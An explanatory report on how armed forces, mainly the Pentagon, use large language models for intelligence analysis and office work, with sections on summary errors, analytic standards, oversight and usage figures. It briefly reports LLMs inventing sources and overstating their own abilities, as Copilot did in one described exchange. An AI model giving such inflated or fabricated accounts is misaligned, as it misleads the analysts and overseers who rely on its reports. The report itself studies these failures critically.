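# Military use of AI for intelligence analysis and administration: uses, reliability and oversight

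## The work, the tools and the usual checks

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for office work as well as in weapons. Intelligence staff use it to search, translate and summarise reports. Administrative staff use it to draft documents, review research proposals and look for foreign ties among the scientists whom the military funds. The newer tools are mostly large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text and then write, summarise and answer questions by predicting likely text. The Pentagon, as most people call the US Department of Defense, opened a platform named GenAI.mil in December 2025 to give its staff commercial LLMs. (The department has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.)

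Errors in office work can also do harm. A commander may plan around a ship movement that no source reported, and a laboratory may lose its funding because software matched a scientist to the wrong person. Most public documents on the subject come from the United States, so the procedures below are American.

### From a commander's question to a report

Nine of the eighteen organisations in the US intelligence community are part of the Department of Defense. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), military doctrine divides their support for operations into six activities: planning and direction, collection, processing and exploitation, analysis and production, dissemination and integration, and evaluation and feedback. Staff carry out all six continuously throughout an operation.

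In a hypothetical case, a commander wants to know whether a rival navy will move its landing ships out of a port in the next two weeks. Staff record the question as a priority intelligence requirement. Under guidance from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, such requirements are the basis for allocating limited capacity to collect and process information. Collection managers then request satellite images, intercepted calls and reports from human sources. Specialists translate the calls and label the images. An analyst searches this material and older reports, weighs competing explanations and drafts an assessment, which a supervisor edits. The command's intelligence centre sends the result to the commander, whose staff usually ask further questions.

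An LLM can be used at almost any of these points. For open-source intelligence, which works from publicly available information, *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) lists writing search queries, picking names out of text, combining sources and drafting preliminary reports as possible uses. Software can also flag items for an analyst's attention. The survey found that such systems had been demonstrated far more than they had been evaluated. Standard benchmarks, tests on hostile material and trials with human analysts were largely missing.

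An LLM's mistakes are easier to catch at some stages of the work than at others. An analyst can check a poor draft against the sources on screen. But if the LLM's search missed the one relevant intercept, nothing in the draft shows the omission, and all later readers, including the commander, work from that draft.

### From a call for proposals to an award

A military research office publishes a call for proposals that describes the topics it will fund and its selection criteria. Researchers often send a short outline first and a full proposal later. Office staff check that the proposal is complete, scientific reviewers judge it against the published criteria, and a programme officer recommends which proposals to fund. Other staff look into the researchers' foreign positions and funding before an authorised official signs the award. Much of the money goes to fundamental research, which means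 the results may be published openly.

AI can search for similar earlier work, summarise a proposal, draft a reviewer's comments, suggest a score or flag a researcher for a closer look. Scores and flags are harder to check than summaries because they show little of the reasoning behind them.

The award may be a grant or a contract. The government uses a contract to buy something for its own use, such as software or a study, and a grant to support work that serves a public purpose. A grant gives the researcher more freedom over how to do the work. The distinction matters most to those who lose, because a rejected grant applicant has no equivalent to a losing bidder's protest. An agency awards larger contracts through source selection, a formal process in which it must evaluate bids and pick the winner using the factors it announced. A losing bidder who thinks the agency departed from those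 factors can file a protest. A rejected grant applicant may ask for the reviewers' comments or for reconsideration, and can sometimes sue, but judges rarely question an agency's view of scientific merit.

### How an LLM summarises documents

To summarise a set of documents, software places their text in the LLM's input along with an instruction. The LLM handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates how probable each possible next token is, given the documents, the instruction and the summary so far. The software picks a token, adds it to the summary and repeats the process until the summary is complete. This process has no step that checks the finished sentences against the documents. Developers can add one, but the check is often done by an LLM, which also works by predicting tokens.

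A program can also summarise by copying the most important sentences unchanged. LLMs usually paraphrase, which is more prone to false statements, according to the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025). Every LLM has a limit on how much text it can take in at once. When a file exceeds that limit, the software must either cut the documents short or process them in pieces and merge the results.

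Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a common way to use an LLM with large document collections. Software first finds relevant documents, and the LLM then answers from them. *RAG-TESTER* (Maiztegui, Ayerdi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. Software cuts the documents into passages, and an embedding model converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When an analyst asks a question, the software converts it in the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers, and pastes them into the LLM's input with the question.

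An LLM can give a wrong answer even when the search finds the right passage. Maiztegui's team ran 3,000 questions through 24 combinations of LLMs and embedding models and counted 21,633 failures in 72,000 runs, about 30 per cent. This is not an estimate of everyday error, because the team chose difficult passages, included questions that the documents could not answer, and used an LLM to mark the answers. Some searches returned the wrong passages, and some answers left out or misread passages that the search had found.

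*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds several practical causes. A search can miss a document that uses different words from the analyst's. Material in the middle of a long input tends to influence the answer less than material at either end. The LLM sometimes answers from its training data even when the retrieved text contradicts it, and sometimes the retrieved text is itself misleading. Misleading text is a common hazard in intelligence, where adversaries plant false information. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis whose author built a system to follow world events on the social network X, reported weaknesses in handling such material.

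### Four ways a summary fails

Suppose the file on the port contains this report: a dockworker heard from a relative that two of the five landing ships might sail within ten days if fuel arrived, and a second source doubted it. The summary can go wrong in four ways.

| Failure | Sentence in the summary | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | A dockworker saw marines boarding two of the landing ships. | No source mentioned marines. |
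| Omission | A dockworker heard that two landing ships might sail within ten days. | The fuel condition and the second source's doubt are missing. |
| Distortion | A dockworker heard that all five landing ships might sail within ten days if fuel arrived. | The number is wrong. |
| Lost uncertainty | Two landing ships will sail within ten days of the report. | Second-hand talk about what might happen has become a forecast. |

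A hallucination is a statement that an LLM presents as fact but that its source does not support. This includes inventions and most distortions, but not omissions, because a summary can leave out the essential point while every sentence in it remains true. Researchers often use narrower categories. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) has ten for summaries of financial text, including swapped names, reversed negations and dropped hedges. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) has a separate category, "viewpoint distortion", for reporting what somebody said as though it were true.

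Omission may well be the most common of the four. In *GAVEL*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) had 12 LLMs summarise 100 American civil rights cases, the longest running to roughly half a million tokens, and compared the results with summaries by legal experts. For the best performer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 66.6 per cent of the checklist facts in its summaries matched the experts', but the summaries contained only 55.3 per cent of the facts that the experts had included. For ten of the 12 models, the first figure was at least ten points higher than the second. Extracting the facts piece by piece recovered much of what the summaries had omitted.

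Those models dated from 2025. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested a later group that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. People who did not know who had written each summary ranked the human one above each model's in 66 to 90 per cent of comparisons. They rated the human summaries as more informative and more faithful to the source, but the GPT and Claude summaries as more coherent. This is a problem because a supervisor short of time may take smooth prose as a sign of careful work.

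Omissions are also hard to detect by machine because, as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, a missing fact leaves nothing in the summary to inspect. Their method changes one fact in the source, say "three quarters" to "two thirds", and measures how much the change alters the probability that an LLM assigns to the existing summary. If the summary contains the fact, the probability should drop. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the method scored between 0.76 and 0.83, against 0.64 for the best rival that used only the text. The score fell to about 0.6 once the team accounted for the effect of changes in wording alone. Someone also has to tell the program which fact to look for, and identifying that fact is the hard part of checking for omissions.

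The largest test of whether LLM summaries drop uncertainty comes from science. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 LLM summaries with the original abstracts and articles, looking for findings about particular patients or samples that had turned into general truths or recommendations. LLM summaries of medical articles were nearly five times as likely as experts' summaries to contain such broad claims. Asking for accuracy did not help. When ChatGPT-4o summarized medical abstracts, the excess of broad conclusions over the originals rose from 45 to 60 percentage points with that request. The problem varies by product, since the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in this respect. It may also have shrunk, because the models tested dated from 2023 to early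 2025.

### The rules for intelligence analysis

American analysts have worked under written quality rules since before LLMs existed. In 2004 Congress required the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies, to put someone in charge of the quality of finished intelligence. The Belfer Center (2024) traces Intelligence Community Directive 203 to that requirement. ODNI first set the standards in 2007 and revised and reapproved them in 2015 and 2023, according to its page *IC Analytic Standards*.

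ODNI's directive *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires analysis to be objective, independent of politics, timely and based on all available sources. Analysis must also meet nine tradecraft standards. Analysts must describe how good their sources are, explain their uncertainty, separate reported information from their own assumptions and judgements, and consider alternative explanations. They must also show why the matter is relevant to the reader, argue clearly while acknowledging contrary information, explain any change from earlier judgements, be as accurate as the evidence allows, and use visual material where it helps. They must express likelihood using a fixed vocabulary.

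| Probability | Term | Permitted alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

Analysts use "likely" to describe an event and "high confidence" to describe the evidence for a judgement. ODNI forbids them to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, a rule an LLM can easily break when it condenses two sentences into one.

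Readers also cannot assume that "likely" means the same in an LLM's output as in an analyst's report. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 LLMs to assign probabilities to eleven such expressions. The models ranked the expressions as people do but mostly gave them higher probabilities. For "possible", which is not on ODNI's scale, the models averaged about 51 per cent, while people average 37. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, tried to predict from an LLM's hedges whether its answers were correct, using the probabilities that people give to the same words. The hedges were somewhat informative in seven of eight trials. In the eighth, which tested GPT-4o on school mathematics, they did worse than chance.

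In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, an Air Force intelligence staff calls RAG exceptionally good at quick overviews. But the staff also notes that the same input can yield different outputs and that the LLM may make up its sources. It says a human analyst who behaved this way "would not be trusted at best," and asks how anyone could verify that the results meet the directive.

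### Who checks the work

Supervisors check analysts' work first. ODNI also requires each agency to review samples of its finished reports against the standards. It runs its own reviews across the agencies and prepares the findings for Congress. An ombuds hears analysts' complaints about bias or political pressure.

ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Directive 505, adds rules that keep staff accountable for analysis that draws on AI and require agencies to audit their AI systems periodically. Recipients of intelligence data must be told when AI produced or substantially influenced it, unless security prevents this. Agencies must also keep inputs and outputs traceable "to the maximum extent practicable". The rules do not cover a tool that a parent department supplies for purposes other than intelligence and runs outside intelligence networks. The directive could therefore apply when an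 analyst uses AI to write a threat assessment but not when the same analyst uses it to write a personnel memo. The Federation of American Scientists' public list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, includes the directive and does not mark it as withdrawn.

Several outside or semi-independent bodies provide checks beyond the chain of command. An inspector general is an independent auditor inside a government department. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits agencies for Congress and rules on bid protests, which losing bidders can instead take to the Court of Federal Claims. A court reviewing an agency's decision normally works from the administrative record, the documents the agency considered. If the agency leaves an LLM's output out of that record, the judge may never learn it existed. Congressional committees can demand briefings and documents, set conditions in law and withhold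 money. Britain has rough counterparts in the National Audit Office and Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee.

These reviewers can check only what they are given. A supervisor sees the draft and perhaps the sources, while an auditor may come a year later and see only the final report.

### Three separate questions

Discussions of AI in this work often confuse three questions that need different evidence. One is whether the output is correct. Researchers can test this by giving an LLM material for which they know the right answer, but a result on lawsuits or medical articles may not hold for intercepted calls.

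Another question is whether a reviewer would notice if the output were wrong. Testing the LLM alone cannot answer this, because it also depends on the reviewers, their workload and the material available to them. The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, or to miss what the machine missed. Requiring a human to approve every summary does little to catch errors if the human reads only the summary.

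The last check is whether an outsider can reconstruct what happened. An auditor or a judge needs to know which version of the LLM the staff used, what they asked it, which passages the search returned, what the LLM wrote and what a person then changed. Running the request again is a poor substitute for these records, since the answer may differ the second time and the supplier may have replaced the model. An agency can fail this check even when its decision was correct. For example, a losing bidder whose low score came from an LLM cannot contest the reasoning if nobody kept it.

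## What armed forces say they use AI for

The Pentagon has published many figures on how many people use its AI tools but almost none on how accurate the tools are. Most of the public record consists of press releases, officials' speeches and trade news reports about both. These sources are good evidence of which tools staff have, how many people have tried them and what officials intend them to do, but poor evidence that the tools are accurate or improve decisions, because user counts do not measure whether the output is correct.

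### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial LLMs, on 9 December 2025. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that three million employees, service members and contractors would have AI on their desktops by the end of that week, according to *DOD initiates large-scale rollout of commercial AI models and emerging agentic tools* (2025) in DefenseScoop, a trade news site that covers military technology. Michael named organisational work, intelligence and warfighting as priorities.

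The launch surprised some staff. A pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on office computers, and at least one senior Army official wondered whether hackers had put it there (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, 2026). Posters and an email from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then confirmed that the tool was genuine, according to the Joint Base San Antonio website. Hegseth told all staff to log in, learn the tool and use it in their work "every single day".

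For almost nine months the Pentagon's generative AI portal offered only Gemini for Government, a version of Google's LLM. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil from OpenAI and a government version of Grok, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026). Officials had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude, but a dispute over limits on military use ended that plan.

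All three products are cleared for Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest security level for sensitive but unclassified data, so an intelligence analyst cannot paste a secret report into them. James Mazol, deputy under secretary for research and engineering, said in September 2026 that the Pentagon would also put commercial LLMs on its secret and top-secret networks (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*). The usage figures for GenAI.mil so far mostly describe office work.

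According to publicity for the launch, Gemini would use RAG and draw on Google Search, which "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations". Some service members worried that search results from the open web could instead bring bad information into the answers, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*. The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (2026) noted that, about six months after the launch, the Pentagon had disclosed no error rates or internal quality assessments that could show how reliable the answers were.

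### How many people use it

The most repeated figure for GenAI.mil, 1.5 million daily users, is almost certainly wrong. In mid-2026 Michael told an audience at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that one and a half million people were "using AI every day". The Next Web reported this as 1.5 million daily users, nearly half the workforce. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* quoted the same remark, but the reporter wrote only that 1.5 million personnel were using the platform.

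Other official counts suggest what Michael's number meant. A Pentagon official gave DefenseScoop a total in February. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* reports another, which Jacob Glassman, a senior official for science and technology, gave in April. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, or CDAO (2026), published its own in June, and its head, Cameron Stanley, updated it soon afterwards, as Edwards reported in *Cameron Stanley* (2026). MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reports a weekly figure that Stanley gave in September.

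| Date in 2026 | Figure | What the official counted | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 1.1 million | "unique users" to date | DefenseScoop |
| April | 1.2 million | "discrete users" | DefenseScoop |
| Mid-year | 1.5 million | people using AI "every day" | DefenseScoop |
| 23 June | 1.6 million | personnel who "have used" it | CDAO |
| About 30 June | 1.7 million | users | Edwards |
| 22 September | 1.7 million | personnel who "have used" it | Harper |
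| 22 September | about 500,000 | people using generative AI "pretty much every day" | Harper |
| 23 September | up to 2 million | people using it in a week | MeriTalk |

Michael's 1.5 million falls between the running totals of 1.2 million in April and 1.6 million in late June, so it was very probably the number of people who had ever used GenAI.mil. The best public figure for daily use is Mazol's half a million, about 17 per cent of a workforce of three million. That is also an official's estimate, which Mazol introduced with "I would say".

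Stanley's weekly figure conflicts with Mazol's statement a day earlier that 1.7 million people had ever used the platform, since the number of users in one week cannot exceed the total. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported an even higher weekly figure than MeriTalk did. Stanley may have counted sign-ins instead of people, or included groups that Mazol left out. Mazol's figures are safer to quote because they agree with the earlier totals and separate occasional users from regular ones.

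Reports that GenAI.mil grew from 80,000 users to 1.7 million compare the platform's users with the number of people using AI anywhere in the Pentagon before it opened, mostly with tools that the armed forces had built themselves. Stanley and Mazol both described the 80,000 that way, although Mazol dated it to the start of the second Trump administration in January 2025 and Michael dated it to December. The number also looks low as a baseline, because the Army once reported in *Army Intelligence* that a single tool, CamoGPT, had 75,000 users.

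The high number of users also reflects pressure from leaders. Glassman said that staff were "pressurized to use it" and that leaders were "cattle-driving" everything into GenAI.mil. The Pentagon had lost experienced people through a resignation programme, and a war with Iran had added to the work of those who stayed. Some of them may have turned to an LLM because no colleague was free. Training had not kept up with use. When Michael gave the figure of 1.5 million users, 50,000 people had signed up for training, and there was a waiting list.

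### What staff do with it

Most of the published examples are ordinary paperwork. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) lists summarising policy documents, drafting and reviewing contracting materials, and writing internal reports and compliance checklists. Michael mentioned job descriptions and reports to Congress. Early users wrote memos, made slides and drafted supporting documents for colleagues' award nominations. The Pentagon expects buyers to use Grok for market research and logistics staff to use it for managing supplies.

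The Next Web argued that errors in this kind of work carry fairly low risk, because a human reviewer can catch a misquoted statistic in a draft. That is reasonable if the reviewer checks the draft against the source. Review is less reliable for catching omissions, such as a missing exception for reservists in a summary of a new leave policy.

Staff have also built agents, which here means LLMs with standing instructions for a particular task and sometimes access to files or other software. Some draft after-action reports, analyse operational data or review images. Glassman said in April that staff had made 100,000 agents in two weeks, while The Next Web put the period at just under five weeks. In June the CDAO wrote of "hundreds of thousands" of agents, and about a week later Stanley spoke of more than 100,000. These counts include agents that were tried and abandoned, so they do not measure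 how many are still in use.

Officials usually describe the benefit as time saved. In November 2026, Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, gave two examples of tools his team had built, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. An agent the team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut a piece of cyber work from 100 hours to 15. Another, for the White House's World Cup task force, cut the time to produce a spot report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. These are the developer's own figures. They don't include the time people spent checking the results, and they don't show whether the faster reports contained more mistakes.

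Some tools work from a much narrower set of documents. Army recruiters can ask a chatbot named Staff Sgt. Star which waiver an applicant needs and how to process it. The chatbot draws on a selected set of approved Army procedures, and the Army developed it in less than three months. Recruiters can check its answers against known rules, and they can still ask the senior colleagues who used to answer such questions. However, the Army sees less demand on those colleagues' time as one benefit of the chatbot, so recruiters will presumably ask them less often.

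The Pentagon is also testing agents on the paperwork for an authority to operate, the approval that software needs before it can run on a military network. Stanley said that generative AI could do many of the compliance tasks for which people now type out "massive pages of documents". A mistake in this paperwork could do more damage than one in a job description, because security officials rely on the paperwork to decide whether a system is safe to connect.

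Glassman doubted that anyone would find "cold, hard metrics" for all the gains in efficiency, and compared the task to measuring what offices gained when computers replaced typewriters. He said a short-staffed team had told him that its AI-assisted report to Congress was its best in five years. The comparison is fair for the benefits, which are spread across thousands of small tasks. Errors are easier to measure, because an auditor could check 200 randomly chosen AI-assisted memos against their sources.

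### GAMECHANGER, an earlier search tool

The Pentagon was using language software for administration well before ChatGPT. GAMECHANGER is a search engine for the laws, directives and policies that govern the Defense Department. According to a history published by Brookings, a Washington research institute, the idea came from Jacqueline Tame, an official who had watched operations stall because nobody could work out which policies applied. Counterterrorism planners had to send questions to distant lawyers, who often lacked the facts and answered slowly.

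Tame wanted field operators to describe a mission and get an assessment of what the rules allowed. The department got a more modest tool, which one of its developers called a "Google for DOD policies". Work began in 2018, and the contractor Booz Allen took over development in 2020 with a joint team of 25 to 30 people. The programme received between $8 million and $15 million from 2019 to 2024. Brookings concluded that the tool made policies faster and easier to find.

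The difference between Tame's idea and the finished product affects reliability. A search engine gives a lawyer the directive, and the lawyer decides what it permits. An operator who receives an assessment is given the conclusion, perhaps under time pressure and without the directive at hand. The operator therefore has very little chance of noticing that the software has overlooked a relevant rule, while the lawyer has some.

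On 26 June 2026 the CDAO moved GAMECHANGER's policy search to GenAI.mil so that more staff would find it. By then the collection held more than 50,000 documents. The office said the tool often cut research from months to hours, but its announcement included no measurements. The office also did not say whether staff on the new platform would get a list of documents, as before, or an answer written by an LLM.

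### CamoGPT and the search for diversity material

CamoGPT is a chatbot that the Army began developing in autumn 2023 and first deployed in spring 2024. It can handle both classified and unclassified information, on separate networks. In early 2025 the Army's Training and Doctrine Command, which trains soldiers and writes much of the service's guidance, used it to look for references to diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in training materials, so that the Army could remove those references under an executive order from President Trump.

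WIRED's *The US Army Is Using 'CamoGPT' to Purge DEI From Training Materials* quotes an internal memo seen by its reporters. According to the memo, officials were using CamoGPT to "review policies, programs, publications, and initiatives for DEIA and report findings". So the chatbot produced findings, and officials at the command read them. The memo is fairly strong evidence that the Army used the tool for this purpose, but it doesn't show whether the tool found the right passages.

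Searching for a theme is harder than searching for a word. A lesson on home loans may contain "equity", and a manual on radio networks may recommend a "diversity" of frequencies. An LLM can usually recognize that these uses are unrelated to the theme, but it can also miss a passage that discusses the theme in other words. Reviewers would see the passages flagged by mistake, but not the ones it missed.

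*Enhancing Military Operational Effectiveness through the Integration of CAMO and NIPR GPT*, an article on the U.S. Army's website, warns that CamoGPT and a similar tool, NIPRGPT, can repeat errors and biases in their training data. The article says it is "crucial" that a subject matter expert review their answers.

### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth set out the policy behind much of this activity in an AI strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), dated 9 January 2026. He ordered the department to become "AI-first" and chose seven projects to lead the effort, each with one accountable leader and monthly progress reports. Three of the projects are for warfighting, two are for intelligence and two are for administration.

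The administrative projects are GenAI.mil, which Hegseth wants to offer to all three million staff at every level of classification, and Enterprise Agents, which is to produce a playbook for building AI agents that handle office work. The aims of the intelligence projects are less clear. Open Arsenal is supposed to turn technical intelligence, meaning information about foreign equipment, into new American weapons "in hours not years". Hegseth describes Project Grant only as a change in deterrence from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results", without saying what the software would do.

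Hegseth's orders on data may matter more for everyday intelligence analysis than either project. Every part of the department had 30 days to give the CDAO a catalogue of its data, and the under secretary for intelligence had to arrange "parallel treatment" for intelligence data. Within security guidelines, the CDAO may direct the release of any departmental data to cleared users with a valid purpose. Anyone who refuses a request from the CDAO must justify the refusal within seven days. "Data hoarding is now a national security risk," Hegseth said in a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

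Wider access could reduce one type of RAG error, in which the answer is wrong because the software could not search the database that held the relevant report. It also creates a security problem. Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom gave a hypothetical example at the same conference as Hetrick. An AI system has access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment plans, each properly protected. Somebody asks it which units will struggle over the next 60 days, and it produces a list of military weaknesses that no single document contained.

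A companion memo of the same date covers financial and business data. It split Advana, the department's main data system, into three parts, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*. One part, the War Data Platform, gives agents and other software standard access to data from across the department. Another supports the comptroller's attempt to pass a department-wide financial audit for fiscal year 2028. In July 2026 the Pentagon gave Accenture Federal Services an $821 million order for work on the War Data Platform, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

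Hegseth wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He counted testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and created a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. He wanted new models in use within 30 days of their public release. The Department of War has struggled to keep that pace. It announced ChatGPT for GenAI.mil in February 2026, in *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, but staff did not get it until 31 August. If the department meets the 30-day target, staff will often have stopped using a model by the time a careful evaluation of it is finished.

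In the memo, Hegseth also told the CDAO to develop measures of usage and "mission impact", and wrote that future funding decisions would rest mainly on them, so a manager who wants to keep a tool has good reason to raise its usage figures by getting more people to open it. He also asked for benchmarks of "model objectivity", mainly out of concern that suppliers tune their models ideologically. The public text of the memo contains no order to measure how often the tools get facts wrong or omit them.

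### The Super Intelligence Office

The Chief Digital and AI Office is now called the Super Intelligence Office. The Pentagon announced the change on 13 November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). In September, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The office's programmes, contracts and partnerships continue as before. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean systems more intelligent than people, but the new name does not mean that the office has such systems.

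When the office was called the CDAO, its website listed its senior staff, including separate deputies for intelligence and for enterprise work. By late November, under the new name, the leadership page named only Stanley and a principal deputy, as Vincent found in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026). Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who was running the Maven Smart System, the department's best-known AI programme. An auditor with legal powers can still get that name, but a reporter, a supplier or a soldier with a complaint about the software may not know whom to ask.

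### Intelligence work in the United States

The Maven Smart System, built by the company Palantir, is the Pentagon's main AI platform for combining intelligence from many sources. Commanders and their staffs also use it to follow events on the battlefield and direct forces. The system grew out of Project Maven, which applied image recognition to finding targets. Harper reported that, according to a Pentagon official, more than 100,000 personnel were using the system by September 2026. That total includes many kinds of staff, so it does not show how many users are intelligence analysts or how many rely on an LLM's summaries.

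The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps, has gone further in removing people from the process. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then its director, said in June 2025 that the agency had begun to send out intelligence products that software generates in a standard template, with no human involved in making or distributing them. They go to the agency's usual customers in the government and the armed forces. A supervisor edits human-written intelligence before it goes out, but the first person able to notice a mistake in the automated products may be the customer, who is likely to know less about the images than an analyst.

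During a deployment in the Pacific in 2024, Marines of the 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit tried LLMs on open sources. They used software from the company Vannevar Labs to translate and summarise foreign news and to help write daily and weekly intelligence reports for their commanders. Officers described the work to James O'Donnell, who reported it in *MIT Technology Review* in April 2025. One officer said that the Marines still had to validate the sources themselves. This is better evidence than a press release because the users described their own work and its limits, but it relies on the recollections of a few officers, and nobody compared their reports with reports written without the software.

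### Other countries

NATO announced in April 2025 that it had bought a version of Maven for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters responsible for its military operations. The intended uses include planning and combining intelligence for commanders and their staffs. Britain's Ministry of Defence announced its own partnership with Palantir that September, and its aims included faster planning and decisions. Both announcements came from the buyers and are evidence of what they hoped to get.

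The main evidence about Israel comes from journalists. In March 2025 the *Guardian*, working with *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, reported that Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit, had built an LLM trained on intercepted Arabic phone calls and messages from Palestinians. It was meant to answer analysts' questions about people under surveillance. The reporters relied on people who knew of the project, and they could not establish whether the unit was using the model regularly.

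Much of the evidence about Ukraine's use of AI comes from suppliers. Primer, an American company, told *WIRED* in 2022 that it had adapted its software to transcribe and translate intercepted Russian radio traffic and to pick out passages useful to Ukrainian forces. A supplier knows what its product can do, but it has an interest in describing it favourably and may know little about how analysts use the results.

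China's armed forces publish less about their tools, so outsiders work from research papers, patents and purchasing notices. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers, some of them at the military's Academy of Military Science, had adapted Meta's freely available model Llama to gather and process intelligence. In June 2025 the security company Recorded Future concluded from such documents that the Chinese military was probably adapting LLMs for intelligence tasks and had begun to buy such systems. A paper shows that somebody built a prototype, and a purchasing notice shows that an office wanted to buy something similar, but neither is enough to show that Chinese analysts use LLMs at work.

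## Tests of AI accuracy on intelligence material

The public tests closest to intelligence work use open material, such as the history of past wars, Army manuals, articles about hackers and tweets sent during disasters. In each test, researchers compare an LLM's output with a reference, which may be experts' answers, the source documents or a professionally written report. A poor score can mean that the LLM was wrong, that the reference was wrong or that the question has no single right answer.

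An LLM's description of its own abilities cannot replace such a test. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) describes long conversations with Microsoft's Copilot about intelligence work. Copilot's answers initially described it as having impressive abilities in cybersecurity. It took extended questioning to get answers stating that other software and human professionals handle real-time analysis better.

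### The aims of past wars

In a 2025 thesis at Air University, the US Air Force's centre for professional education, Andrew Keith tested how well ChatGPT and DeepSeek could identify and categorise the political objectives of past wars. ChatGPT agreed with a human research team in 60 per cent of cases and DeepSeek in 53 per cent, according to Air University's *Trustworthy Integration of Large Language Models*. Among other faults, the models misjudged the priority of territorial defence. Keith concluded that decision-makers cannot blindly trust LLMs for high-level strategic analysis.

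In the 1980s the research organisation RAND built an automated wargame in which rule-based programs, nicknamed Sam and Ivan, made decisions for the United States and the Soviet Union. According to Air University's *Modernizing Nuclear Wargaming, Simulation Realism, and the Lessons Learned Pipeline*, government users eventually gave up on it as a decision-making tool because they could no longer interpret or control its rules. An LLM has no written rules to read, so comparing its answers with a reference is one of the few checks available.

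The 60 per cent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many categories there were. With equally common categories, guessing produces agreement half the time if there are two, but only a sixth of the time if there are six. The seven-point difference between the two products could also easily be due to chance in a sample of 100 cases. Newer models have since replaced both versions that Keith could have used in 2025.

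### When the human answers may be wrong

Researchers cannot check an LLM's account of war aims against a definitive set of answers, because governments conceal their aims and change them during a war, and historians still argue about many of them. When an LLM disagrees with the research team, either may be wrong, or both readings may be defensible. Having a second human team code the same cases would help to show how good ChatGPT's 60 per cent is. That result would look respectable if the two teams agreed in 65 per cent of cases, but poor if they agreed in 95 per cent.

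Human judgements can be unreliable even on simpler questions. *CoverageBench* (2026) examined 60 cases in which human assessors apparently judged that a document supported a fact and an LLM judged that it did not. The document supported the fact in only 17 of them. The researchers picked only disagreements, so the result does not give the assessors' overall error rate. They also inferred the assessors' view from judgements made for a different purpose, which may explain some of the mistakes.

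Experts judge summaries much more reliably than crowd workers do. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) analysed ratings of whether 1,600 summaries were consistent with their sources. On a scale where 1 means perfectly reliable, ratings from three experts scored 0.90 and ratings from five crowd workers scored 0.50.

Research on political texts gives a more favourable picture of LLMs than Keith's thesis does. *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding* (*American Journal of Political Science*, 2026) reports that LLMs can estimate parties' policy positions about as well as experts. For the policy declarations of coalition governments, PoliSciData reports that LLMs' estimates fitted standard models of government formation better than hand-coded ones did, so the human coding may have been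 the poorer measure in that case.

However, a party manifesto usually states the party's position, while an analyst often has to infer a government's war aims from its conduct. The LLMs and the experts diverged on decentralisation, a subject on which parties avoid stating unpopular views. The AJPS paper treats this as a finding about the parties, not a flaw in the method. It would be a flaw in intelligence analysis, because much of an analyst's job is working out what people have chosen not to say. Keith's result is therefore good evidence that two LLMs could not replace that research team, but weaker evidence of how often the LLMs were wrong.

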